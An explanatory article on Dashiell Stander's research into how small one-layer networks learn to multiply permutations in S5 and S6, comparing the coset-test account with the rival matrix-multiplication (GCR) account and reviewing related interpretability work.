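# Dashiell Stander and how small neural networks learn to multiply permutations

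## Who Dashiell Stander is, and the task the networks learn

Dashiell Stander is a machine-learning researcher and the first author of *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how small neural networks learn to multiply permutations. Multiplying two permutations means finding the single reordering that gives the same result as applying one reordering of a few objects and then another. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a network's weights and internal values how it gets its answers. Stander and colleagues claim to have completely reverse-engineered networks with one hidden layer that had learned to multiply permutations of five objects (the group S5) and of six (S6). On their account, the neurons test whether the product lies in particular cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that together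 make up a group, and the combined tests rule out every permutation but one. Earlier in 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had studied the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it multiplies matrices. Stander's team rebuilt their experiment and found no mechanism in the weights that multiplies matrices.

### The public record

Stander's affiliation on the paper is EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute. It began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server to organise an open replication of the language model GPT-3. The affiliation is weak evidence that Stander had a job there, because EleutherAI writes that its server "does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers, and collaborators". Stander still gave the affiliation in June 2025. EleutherAI's *Staff* page did not list Stander on 2 December 2026,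 though Stander may contribute in some other way.

According to the team's statement of contributions, Stander wrote the code for training the networks and for the group Fourier transform (explained below), ran the first analyses on S5, and was the first to find what the team later called the coset circuit. Stander also worked out formal properties of the circuit, and designed and ran causal experiments, in which a researcher changes a value inside a network and checks whether the output changes as the theory predicts. Qinan Yu ran training jobs, did most of the analysis of S6, and designed the neuron-removal experiments and some of the causal experiments. Honglu Fan worked on the formal properties. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, helped scope the problem and plan the core experiments. Stander and colleagues (2024) presented the work as a poster at the International Conference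 on Machine Learning.

The rest of Stander's published work lies outside interpretability. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), on which Stander is fourth of seven authors, shows how to make and edit images from a text prompt without training a new model. The method uses CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to steer the image generator VQGAN towards a picture that fits the prompt. Stander is also one of 27 authors of *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The team trained two seven-billion-parameter language models on this text and got results comparable to those of Llama 1 and 2 at the same size. Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox* record credits Stander with 32 of the 1,885 commits to GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's library for training large language models.

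ML Anthology's *Stander, Dashiell* page lists three publications, and only the coset paper is about interpretability. Stander does not appear to have published talks or essays on the subject, so the only source for Stander's views on it is that paper, which Stander wrote with three other people.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation of n objects is a function that sends each number from 1 to n to a number in that range and never sends two to the same place. The shortest way to write one is to list where 1, 2, 3 and so on go, so 213 is the permutation of three objects that sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 alone. Multiplying permutations means applying one after the other, from right to left, as in function composition. The product στ applies τ first and then σ, so (στ)(i) = σ(τ(i)).

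The permutation σ = 213 swaps 1 and 2, and τ = 132 swaps 2 and 3. The product στ applies τ first and then σ. Under it, 1 stays at 1 and then goes to 2, 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and 3 goes to 2 and then to 1, so στ = 231. The other order gives τσ = 312, so order matters, which makes permutations harder than ordinary addition.

(Readers who compare this with the paper should know that Stander and colleagues state the same right-to-left rule but work their examples by moving positions about, which reverses the result. For σ = 4321 and τ = 3214 they print 4123, where composing functions gives 2341. The theory does not suffer, but "left" and "right" trade places in the examples.)

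There are 120 permutations of five objects (the group S5) and 720 of six (S6). The network receives two permutations from one group and has to output their product, which is one of the 120 or 720 permutations in that group. S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs, and S6 has 518,400. Training uses 40% of the pairs, or 5,760 for S5 and 207,360 for S6, and the rest are used for testing.

The network receives each permutation as a one-hot vector, a list of 120 (or 720) entries with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. These vectors contain no information about how permutations are related, so the vectors for 21345 and 12345 are no more alike than those for any other two. The network has to learn anything it encodes about swaps, fixed objects or parity from the answers in the training pairs.

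### The network

Stander and colleagues used the architecture of the earlier study. The left and right permutations have separate embeddings, E₁ and E₂, which are matrices that each turn a one-hot vector into a list of d learned numbers. The network joins the two lists end to end and multiplies the result by a weight matrix W with one row per neuron. Each neuron then applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the neurons' outputs into one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

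Because the two lists sit side by side, the first d columns of W touch only the left permutation and the last d touch only the right. If L and R stand for these two halves, and x and y for the one-hot vectors of the inputs g and h, then

W · (E₁x, E₂y) = L E₁x + R E₂y.

A neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, is therefore a(g) + b(h), where a depends only on the left permutation g and b only on the right permutation h. On S5, a and b are each a list of 120 numbers, so 240 numbers, few enough to print and inspect, determine how a neuron responds to all 14,400 pairs.

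The sum also limits what a neuron can do before the ReLU. For example, the product is an odd permutation exactly when one input is odd and the other even. No score of the form a(g) + b(h) can be positive in both of those cases and negative when the inputs are both odd or both even, because the two pairs of scores have the same total. Anything that depends on both inputs jointly must come from the ReLU and from how the unembedding adds up the neurons.

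The team trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. It reports widths from 128 to 4,096 neurons for S5 and from 256 to 4,096 for S6, with embeddings of 256 or 512 numbers. Training lasted 250,000 passes through the data for S5 and 200,000 for S6, using Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. Training many networks matters because those that start from different random weights can learn different solutions, so a mechanism found in one network might be peculiar to it.

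### Grokking

A network can score perfectly on 5,760 training pairs by memorizing them, but that doesn't help with the other 8,640. At first, the networks seem to do this. Their accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% early, while their accuracy on the held-out pairs stays poor for a long time before also climbing to 100%, with no change to the data. Power and colleagues first identified this pattern, called grokking, in 2022. The 128 networks on S5 ended with a mean accuracy of 0.9999.

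Researchers have offered more than one explanation for the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute it to a mismatch between training loss and test loss. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, the training loss looks like an L and the test loss like a U, so there are large weights at which the network fits its training data but still fails on new data. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) studied addition modulo a number and argued that the network first behaves much like a kernel method, a simpler kind of learner whose features stay fixed, and leaves that regime only after it has overfitted. Stander and colleagues analysed networks that had finished grokking, and their claims concern the solution a network ends with, not the cause of the delay.

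Tasks like this appeal to people who reverse-engineer networks because the set of possible inputs is small enough to run through completely, and the correct answer is always known. Mathematicians have also catalogued every subgroup of S5 and S6, so a researcher can compare a puzzling neuron with everything on the list, which nobody can do for a neuron in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues had already shown in January 2023 that networks trained on modular addition build their answer from waves of a few frequencies. Modular addition is multiplication in a group where order makes no difference, so permutations are a natural next step.

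The catalogue's drawback is that it makes plausible explanations easy to find. Subgroups and matrix representations are two ways of describing the same group, so a pattern in the weights that fits one description may well fit the other. Understanding how this happens requires a little of the theory of both.

### Subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The permutations of n objects form the group Sₙ. S₃ has six elements (123, 213, 132, 321, 231 and 312) and is big enough to illustrate most of what follows.

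Any permutation is a product of swaps of two objects. The number of swaps can vary, but it is always even or always odd for a given permutation, which is called even or odd accordingly. In S3 the even permutations are 123, 231 and 312. The sign of a permutation is +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the sign of a product of permutations is the product of their signs.

A subgroup is a subset that is closed under multiplication and inverses. The permutations in S3 that leave 3 in place form the subgroup H = {123, 213}. Multiplying both elements of H on the left by g = 321, which swaps 1 and 3, gives the left coset gH = {321, 231}, the permutations that send 3 to 1. Multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg = {321, 312}, the permutations that send 1 to 3. In general, the left cosets of H group permutations by where 3 goes, and the right cosets group them by what goes to 3. The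 left cosets have equal size, do not overlap and cover the whole group, as do the right cosets. In S5, the subgroup that fixes 5 has 24 of the 120 elements, so it has five left cosets and five right cosets.

Any other object could take the place of 3, and conjugation makes this precise. For a subgroup H and an element g, the conjugate subgroup gHg⁻¹ consists of every product ghg⁻¹ with h in H. With H and g as above, it is {123, 132}, the permutations that fix 1. Conjugate subgroups have the same structure but may contain different elements. The set {321, 231}, the permutations that send 3 to 1, is both a left coset of the subgroup that fixes 3 and a right coset of the subgroup that fixes 1. In general, every left coset of a subgroup is a right coset of one of its conjugates, because gH = (gHg⁻¹)g. The coset account depends on this fact.

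Two subgroups can have the same structure without being conjugate. S6 contains six copies of S5 that each fix one object, and six more that fix none. Conjugation never turns a copy of one kind into a copy of the other.

The even permutations are a different kind of exception. They form a subgroup, the alternating group Aₙ, which conjugation maps to itself, so its left and right cosets coincide. Mathematicians call such a subgroup normal. The cosets of a normal subgroup that contain two elements determine which coset contains their product, so an odd permutation times an even one, for example, is always odd. S5 has 156 subgroups, and A5 is the only normal one apart from the whole group and the identity subgroup. For the others, the left cosets of two elements do not in general determine the left coset of their product.

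### Representations and characters

A representation assigns each group element σ an invertible matrix ρ(σ) so that multiplying elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(στ) = ρ(σ)ρ(τ). The obvious representation of S3 uses 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. This representation splits into smaller ones because shuffling never changes a vector whose coordinates are all equal. The remaining two dimensions form a representation that can be pictured as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3. The swaps become reflections, and 231 and 312 become rotations by a third of a turn.

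This one does not split any further, so it is an irreducible representation, or irrep. S3 has two others, both of dimension one: the trivial irrep, which sends every element to 1, and the sign irrep. S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and S6 has eleven.

The character of a representation is the function that takes each group element to the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. For the triangle irrep it is 2 at the identity, 0 at each swap and −1 at each rotation. The corresponding irrep of S5 has dimension four, and its character is the number of objects that the permutation fixes, minus one. It equals 4 at the identity and is at most 2 anywhere else. A character takes the same value at σ and at every conjugate gσg⁻¹, so it cannot distinguish one swap from another. But because it peaks at the identity, it can be used to test whether an element is the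 identity, and the representation account of Chughtai, Chan and Nanda relies on that peak.

Irreps also play the part that frequencies play in ordinary signal processing. The Fourier transform of a function f on a group G attaches a matrix to each irrep, f̂(ρ) = Σ f(a)ρ(a), with the sum running over all elements a. The function is then a sum of components, one per irrep:

f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d tr[f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹)],

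where |G| is the number of elements in the group, d is the dimension of ρ and the sum runs over the irreps. The two halves of a neuron's pre-activation, a(g) and b(h), are functions on the group, so Stander's code could split each of them in this way.

For example, let f be 1 on the permutations in S3 that fix 3 and 0 on the rest. Its trivial component is its average value, 1/3. Its sign component is zero, because one of the two permutations that fix 3 is even and the other is odd. The rest of f comes from the triangle irrep. Similarly, in S5, the function that is 1 on the permutations that fix 5 and 0 on the rest is a constant plus a component from a single four-dimensional irrep. A neuron whose values followed that function would match both a coset pattern and an irrep pattern perfectly.

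## How the coset account says a network multiplies permutations

According to Stander and colleagues, almost every neuron in these networks tests for one coset. Training adjusts the left and right parts of its pre-activation, a(g) and b(h), until they sum to zero if and only if the product gh lies in that coset. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative, and a positive sum makes the neuron fire, giving an output above zero after the ReLU. When a neuron fires, gh therefore can't be any element of its coset.

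### Sign neurons

The simplest case uses the alternating group A5, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. The neuron's left value is the sign of the left permutation g, and its right value is minus the sign of the right permutation h, so its pre-activation is sgn(g) − sgn(h). If both inputs are even or both are odd, the values cancel, and the product is even. An even permutation times an odd one gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the neuron fires. An odd permutation times an even one gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. (The paper's diagram shows this correctly, but its numbered list of cases swaps the last two.)

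The neuron fires for only one of the two combinations that make an odd product. The product is therefore always odd when the neuron fires, but when it doesn't, the product is even in two of the three remaining combinations and odd in the third. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires for an odd permutation times an even one. The two outputs add up to 2 for every odd product and 0 for every even one. No single sum a(g) + b(h) could produce this result.

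Every network the team trained had at least two sign neurons. These neurons can't identify a product on their own, because knowing that a product in S5 is even still leaves 60 candidates.

### A neuron for one coset

Sign neurons are easy to build because A5 is normal, so the cosets of the two inputs determine the coset of the product. For other subgroups, the networks use pairs of conjugate subgroups. Let H1 be the subgroup of S5 that fixes 1, and H5 the subgroup that fixes 5. As in the S3 example, the two subgroups share a coset: the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 are both a right coset of H1 and a left coset of H5. (In the paper's reversed notation, they send 1 to 5.)

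In the product gh, the right permutation h acts first and sends 5 to some object k. The left permutation g sends some object j to 1. So gh sends 5 to 1, and belongs to that set, exactly when j and k are the same object.

The paper's example neuron has these values:

| Object (j or k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if g sends j to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if h sends 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

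The left value is 6 − 2j and the right value is 2k − 6, so the pre-activation is 2(k − j). It is zero only when j = k.

There are 25 combinations of j and k, and each covers 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of permutations. In five combinations, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. In ten, k is larger than j and the neuron fires, so the product is definitely not in the coset. In the other ten, k is smaller, the sum is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The neuron therefore outputs zero in 15 combinations, but the product sends 5 to 1 in only five of them. The first version of the paper, by Stander and colleagues, describes a zero output as a sign that the product is "probably" in the coset, but with these values the chance is one in three.

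A partner neuron with both sets of values reversed recovers the lost cases. Its pre-activation is −x when the first neuron's is x, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. So the two outputs add up to 2|k − j|, which is zero if the product sends 5 to 1 and at least 2 if it doesn't.

For example, the left permutation g = 25413 sends 4 to 1, so its left value is −2. The table shows what happens with three right permutations.

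| Right permutation h | h sends 5 to | Right value | Sum | Neuron's output | Partner's output | Product gh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31524 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42351 |
| 31425 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 42153 |
| 31542 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 42315 |

Only the first product sends 5 to 1, and it is the only one for which both neurons are inactive. The first neuron's output alone would not distinguish the first row from the third.

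Trained networks are less tidy than this. In the S5 networks, each coset has between one and fifteen neurons, with a median of about four, and those neurons may assign different values to the cosets. When a coset has only one neuron, that neuron has no partner and misses some products outside the coset, so the network has to use other cosets to exclude the wrong answers.

### From 25 tests to one answer

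The same construction works for any two objects. For each object b and each possible destination a, a group of neurons can test whether the product sends b to a, which makes 25 tests for S5. Of the five tests for a given object, four fire, and the silent one gives the object's destination. The five silent tests together determine the permutation. For the product 42351, they are "1 to 4", "2 to 2", "3 to 3", "4 to 5" and "5 to 1".

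The network never has to decode this explicitly, because the unembedding can give the correct answer the highest score by addition. If each test subtracts its output from the scores of the 24 permutations in its coset, the correct answer loses nothing, because it lies only in the five cosets whose tests output zero. Any other permutation sends at least two objects to the wrong place, so it lies in at least two cosets whose tests fire, and loses at least 2 points for each. For example, if the correct answer is 42351, then 42315 agrees with it on the first three objects but loses points from the tests "4 to 1" and "5 to 5".

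In the trained networks, a neuron that fires lowers the scores of permutations in its coset and raises the scores of those outside. Stander's team plotted the combined effect of four neurons that test whether the product fixes 1. With one neuron, the scores of permutations inside and outside the coset overlap heavily because the neuron misses many cases, but with all four they overlap very little.

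*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which coset tests guarantee perfect accuracy. For every coset in use, some neuron must fire whenever the product lies outside it. The unembedding must give equal weight to all permutations outside the coset and lower weight to those inside, and it must have no separate bias term. The cosets must also be varied enough to exclude every wrong answer. The idealised scheme above meets these conditions, but trained networks don't match them closely, and the coset account by itself leaves much of the choice of weights open.

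The construction also extends beyond subgroups that fix an object. Stander's team proved a lemma about subgroups that have only two double cosets. A double coset of H and K is the set of all products hgk, with h from H, k from K and g fixed. H1 and H5 have two double cosets, one containing the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 and the other containing the remaining 96. For such subgroups, multiplying a right coset of one subgroup by its matching left coset of a conjugate gives exactly the shared coset, and any other combination gives everything outside it. In S5, the proper subgroups that qualify are A5, the five that fix an object, and six of order 20.

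Other subgroups give a more complicated table. The subgroup that keeps 4 and 5 together as a pair, in either order, has three double cosets, because a permutation can send the pair {4, 5} to itself, to a pair that shares one object with it, or to a pair that shares none. When the cosets don't match, the product may then be limited to only some of the permutations outside the shared coset.

The tests can still identify the product. The paper states that the decoding works for every subgroup of Sₙ except Aₙ, and a short argument supports this for proper subgroups of S5. Each conjugate of a subgroup has one coset that contains the product. The intersection of these cosets has as many elements as the intersection of the conjugates, and the intersection of the conjugates is always a normal subgroup of S5. A proper subgroup other than A5 contains no normal subgroup of S5 except the identity, so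 the product is the only permutation that all the cosets share.

### How the team found the pattern

The team first saw that individual neurons concentrated on single irreps, but this did not suggest a mechanism. In the first version of the paper, the team reports "extensive manual effort and many dead-ends" before it noticed an odd pattern in a histogram of one neuron's pre-activations, where permutations in the same coset of a 20-element subgroup all had nearly the same value.

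This subgroup, F20, is a Frobenius group. If the five objects are the numbers 0 to 4, it consists of the maps that send x to ax + b modulo 5, with a not zero. There are four choices for a and five for b, which gives 20 maps. F20 has six cosets in S5, so the 120 values in the histogram fell into a few narrow spikes. F20 is less obvious than the subgroups that fix an object, and a researcher guessing the mechanism in advance would probably not have started with it.

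To check whether other neurons behaved in this way, the team defined a measure of how strongly a function f on the group concentrates on the cosets of a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

A score of zero means f is constant on every coset. The team could compute this score for all 156 subgroups of S5, or all 1,455 of S6, and take the subgroup with the lowest score as the neuron's match. It did this separately for the left and right halves of each neuron.

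Two subgroups are special cases. The whole group has one coset, whose variance is the total variance, so it always scores 1. The lowest score therefore never exceeds 1, and if it is below 1, some smaller subgroup does better than no division at all. The one-element subgroup always scores zero, because each of its cosets contains a single permutation and so has no variance. The search has to exclude this subgroup, or every neuron would look like a perfect coset neuron.

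The formula adds the variances within the cosets instead of averaging them, so a subgroup with n cosets scores below 1 only if its cosets account for more than 1 − 1/n of the variance. This threshold is half for A5, four fifths for a subgroup that fixes an object and five sixths for F20. Adding the variances also means that the search tends to pick the largest subgroup that fits. A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup inside H, but smaller subgroups have more cosets over which to add up any remaining noise.

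The paper follows one F20 neuron through training. At step 100,000, its left values had a variance of 5.23 and a score of 2.96 for F20. By step 130,000, the variance had risen to 9.06 and the score had fallen below 10⁻⁵. The division into cosets already explained about half the variance at step 100,000, because a score of 2.96 spread over six cosets means that the average variance within a coset was about half the total. This is consistent with the histogram, where the neuron already had strongly negative values on one of the six cosets at that step. The paper is therefore too strict in treating any score of 1 or more as a sign that the cosets explain nothing.

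Across all the S5 and S6 networks, over 99.2% of neurons had a lowest score below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. In an S5 network that the team presents as typical, the median score fell abruptly from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on held-out pairs became small. Wu and colleagues later trained 100 networks on S5 and found the coset pattern in every one they examined. The pattern is therefore well established, whatever its role in the computation.

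### Removing neurons

To test whether the pattern in the weights contributes to the answer, Stander and colleagues removed neurons according to their scores and measured accuracy again. When they removed every neuron with a lowest score of 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. This is a mild test because few neurons score that high.

Stricter thresholds are more informative. After removal of all neurons scoring at least 10⁻⁵, 24 of its 128, the median network still answered every pair correctly. So did the network at the 25th percentile, which began to lose accuracy only at a threshold of 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁷, many networks failed, but the median network still scored 100% after losing 42 neurons. A threshold that low also removes neurons such as the F20 example, which are coset neurons by any reasonable standard. The team also removed neurons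 from the other end of the scale and found that the neurons most concentrated on cosets accounted for most of each network's performance.

The first version of the paper reports a larger contrast, but there the team selected neurons by how strongly they concentrated on one irrep. Networks that kept only neurons with more than 90% concentration had a mean accuracy of 98.2% over 107 runs on S5 and 100% over 24 runs on S6. When the team removed those neurons and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 8% on S5 and 4% on S6. A theory based on irreps predicts the same result, so this experiment can't be evidence for cosets over irreps.

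Removal experiments show which neurons a network needs, but not how those neurons work. The team relied on its causal experiments to investigate that.

### Which subgroups the networks use

The mixture of subgroups varied between training runs. The S5 networks formed neurons for A5, for the copies of S4 that fix one object, and for F20, A4, S3 and S2 × S3 (the type of subgroup that keeps a pair together). The lemma does not cover A4, S3 or S2 × S3, because each has more than two double cosets.

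Every network had only a few sign neurons. With enough neurons, a network could solve the whole task using any of the other subgroups, but the networks did not use them equally. Each had at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one object, and networks that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup generally relied on this kind. Many networks mixed several kinds, often including a subgroup with only one or two neurons.

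The S6 networks formed neurons for A6, S5, A5 and S3 × S3. Some networks also used the unusual copies of S5 that fix none of the six objects, and the matching copies of A5. Neurons for these copies can't be testing where a single object goes, so a list of destinations, like the 25 tests above, describes only the most common version of the mechanism.

### Cosets in other networks

Later work has found cosets in networks with other designs. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to read a sequence of group elements and give the running product after each one. Their recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step, often learned which coset the product was in before they learned the product itself. Three LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, went through eight such stages on S5, six of them with subgroups that are not normal. One narrowed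 the product down to cosets of 24 elements, then six, then two, before it tracked the product exactly.

Right cosets suit this task because the current coset and the next element determine the new coset. If the product so far lies in Hq and the next element is x, the new product lies in Hqx. The standard transformers in the study, which don't carry a state forward in this way, used only cosets of normal subgroups. Zhang and Li also took two runs of a recurrent network trained on A5 and swapped the part of the internal state that encoded the coset. The network's later predictions matched the swapped-in coset. This is good evidence that a network can compute with cosets of subgroups that are not normal, but it doesn't replicate Stander's circuit, which combines many simultaneous coset tests to get the exact answer.

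*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) offers weaker support. Its experiments applied linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values) to networks trained on several groups, including S5. The probes identified members of a subgroup more accurately than members of a random subset. But the networks did not learn to multiply within a subgroup any earlier than in the whole group.

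Exact cosets cannot explain how networks learn addition modulo a prime number, because that group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the identity. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) began with moduli that are not prime, where exact cosets exist, and the researchers expected the networks to use them. The networks often learned only one frequency that matched exact cosets, alongside others that did not, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved in much the same way. The paper concludes that the networks use "approximate cosets", a looser grouping that includes Stander's exact cosets as a special case.

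## The representation account, Stander's objections, and universality

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed the rival explanation, that the networks multiply matrices, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They named the algorithm group composition via representations (GCR). Sam Marks contributed the core idea, and Nanda developed the complete version.

### The GCR algorithm

GCR uses an irrep ρ and has three steps:

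1. The embeddings turn the inputs g and h into the matrices ρ(g) and ρ(h).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh).
3. For each candidate answer c, the unembedding multiplies ρ(gh) by ρ(c⁻¹) and takes the trace. The score of c is therefore the character χ(ghc⁻¹).

When c is the correct answer, ghc⁻¹ is the identity, so ρ maps it to the identity matrix, whose trace is d, the dimension of ρ. No other candidate can score higher, because in a suitable basis every matrix in an irrep of a finite group preserves lengths. No diagonal entry can then exceed 1, so the trace cannot exceed d. The trace equals d only if the matrix is the identity matrix.

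An irrep may send elements other than the identity to the identity matrix. The sign irrep sends every even permutation there, so on S5 it leaves 60 candidates tied for first place. The correct answer ranks first without ties if the irrep is faithful, meaning it sends only the identity to the identity matrix.

The triangle irrep of S3 is faithful. If g = 213 and h = 132, both matrices are reflections, and their product is the rotation for 231. The candidate 231 scores 2, the other two even permutations score −1, and the three odd ones score 0. A network that uses several irreps adds up their scores. The correct answer gets the highest score from each irrep, so it also gets the highest total.

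Step 3 is easy for a network because the trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of 16 products of entries, and the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) can be fixed weights in the unembedding. Step 2 is harder because both matrices change with the input, while the hidden layer can only add numbers and apply a ReLU.

The algorithm also covers modular addition. Addition modulo 113 forms a cyclic group, whose irreps can be written as rotations of the plane. For frequency f, the number k becomes a rotation by the angle 2πfk/113. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so candidate c scores 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113), which peaks when c is the sum. These are the waves that Nanda and colleagues found. In GCR, each frequency is an irrep, and the trigonometric method for modular addition is one case of a method that works for any finite group.

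### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues closely examined a 128-neuron network trained on S5. If it used GCR, its scores should be sums of characters, which a researcher can check without looking at the weights. The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the character of the standard irrep, the four-dimensional one whose character depends on the number of fixed objects, 0.51 with the sign character, and zero with every other character. Together, the standard and sign characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the team kept only this part of the scores, the loss on test pairs fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

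The weights showed the same two irreps. Each embedding used only 17 of a possible 120 independent dimensions. Sixteen of these matched the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices, and one matched the sign. No neuron used both irreps; 119 used the standard irrep, seven used the sign irrep and two never fired.

The team then looked for the product matrix ρ(gh) in the neurons' outputs. It accounted for only 11.3% of the variance among the standard neurons, but the network depended on it. Removing the directions that carry the standard irrep's ρ(gh) raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the directions that carry ρ(g) and ρ(h) made no difference. The team also recovered the 4 × 4 product matrices from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

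The case is strong because the same two irreps appear in the embeddings, the neurons and the scores, and performance collapses when the team removes what the network should need if GCR is correct. The gap is in step 2, where the paper explains how a ReLU could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional irreps, whose matrices are single numbers.

### How coset tests produce the same evidence

Stander and colleagues reproduced almost all of these results but dispute how to interpret them. Their main reply is that a network that counts shared cosets will also have scores that correlate with characters.

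The idealised scheme of 25 destination tests for S5 shows why. If every test that fires outputs 1, a candidate c loses a point for each of its five cosets that does not contain gh, so its score is the number of cosets it shares with gh, minus five. They share one coset for each object that they send to the same place, so the number of shared cosets equals the number of objects that ghc⁻¹ fixes. The standard character χ of a permutation is the number of objects it fixes, minus one, so the score of c is χ(ghc⁻¹) − 4. The scheme therefore gives GCR's scores, up to a constant, without multiplying matrices.

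Stander and colleagues prove a more general result about any subgroup H. The group permutes the cosets of H, and the matrices for these permutations form a representation. The function that is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere has Fourier components only on the irreps in that representation. If it contains only the trivial irrep and one other, counting shared cosets gives a constant plus a component from the other irrep, which can correlate with that irrep's character. This is the case for the subgroups of S5 that fix an object and for F20, where the other irrep is five-dimensional.

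The evidence from the weights is ambiguous in the same way. Once their averages are subtracted, the patterns for the 25 cosets span the same 16-dimensional space as the entries of the standard irrep. An embedding that stores coset membership would therefore pass the test for a table of matrices.

Recovering the product matrices is weaker evidence of how the network works than it sounds. Chughtai and colleagues recovered them from the part of the activations that lies in the space spanned by the entries of ρ(gh). Everything in that space is a linear combination of those entries, so if the neurons span all 16 dimensions, a change of basis will give the matrices regardless of how the network computed its activations.

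Even the variance figures fit a coset neuron. Neither paper makes this comparison, but the example neuron that tests whether the product sends 5 to 1 is simple enough to work out by hand:

| Part of the neuron's output | Share of variance in the trained network's standard neurons | Share calculated for the example coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on g alone | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Depends on h alone | 37.1% | 38.8% |
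| Depends on the product gh alone | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The 11.8% comes from the coset test. The neuron's average output over all pairs with a given product is 0 if the product is in the coset and 2 if it is not. Removing this part from every neuron would remove the information the coset tests provide about the product, so the coset account also predicts the jump in loss.

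### Where the two accounts differ

Stander's team looked for a table of matrices in the embeddings and for matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, and found neither except for the sign irrep. In the first version of their paper, they trace the earlier team's mistake to the multiplication step, saying that the earlier team "could not find a precise mechanism for matrix-matrix multiplications".

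The coset pattern is better evidence against GCR than the failure to find its mechanism, which does not prove that the mechanism is absent. Under GCR, the left half of a standard neuron could be any mixture of 16 matrix entries, and a typical mixture takes many values across the 120 permutations. The neurons that test for a single object's destination take only five values, one for each coset. GCR allows such mixtures, because the coset patterns lie in the same 16 dimensions, but it does not explain why nearly every neuron ends up with one.

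The unembedding weights give some further support. The final version of the paper reports an average correlation of 0.81 between the unembedding weights of neurons that test for the same coset (the first version reports nearly 100%). The correlation is about zero for neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate. The neurons therefore form finer groups than irreps do. The near-zero figure alone is weak evidence, since two neurons that carried different entries of the same matrix could also have uncorrelated weights. The high correlation within each coset is harder to explain under GCR.

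Stander and colleagues also argue that there are too few irreps to account for the circuits, since S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. Comparing those totals overstates the problem, because many of the subgroups are conjugate copies. Up to conjugation there are only 19, and the S5 networks formed neurons for just six types of subgroup. But the underlying point is sound, because an irrep does not determine a subgroup. A neuron that uses only the standard irrep could be constant on the cosets of a subgroup that fixes one object, or on those of a subgroup that keeps a pair together.

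The relation between subgroups and irreps is also a problem for the coset account. A function that is constant on the cosets of a pair-preserving subgroup can combine the standard irrep with a five-dimensional one. For example, the function that is 1 on the subgroup and 0 elsewhere gets 55.6% of its variance from the standard irrep and 44.4% from the five-dimensional one. But trained neurons concentrate on a single irrep, and Stander and colleagues admit that they cannot explain why. This concentration follows from GCR, in which each circuit uses one irrep.

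Later work on modular addition supports the objection to matrix tables. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that neurons with the same frequency have waves with different starting points, which a single table of rotation matrices does not explain. It suggests that the embeddings hold scaled projections of the matrices, each along some direction. The paper also notes that about 5% of the embedding weights in one training regime had absolute values above 1, which no entry of a rotation matrix can have. That argument is weaker, since a network could store a multiple of each matrix and rescale it later.

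### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues studied group multiplication to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. If the hypothesis is true, findings from small networks should carry over to the large ones people use. Otherwise, the team argues, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that can examine each large network directly.

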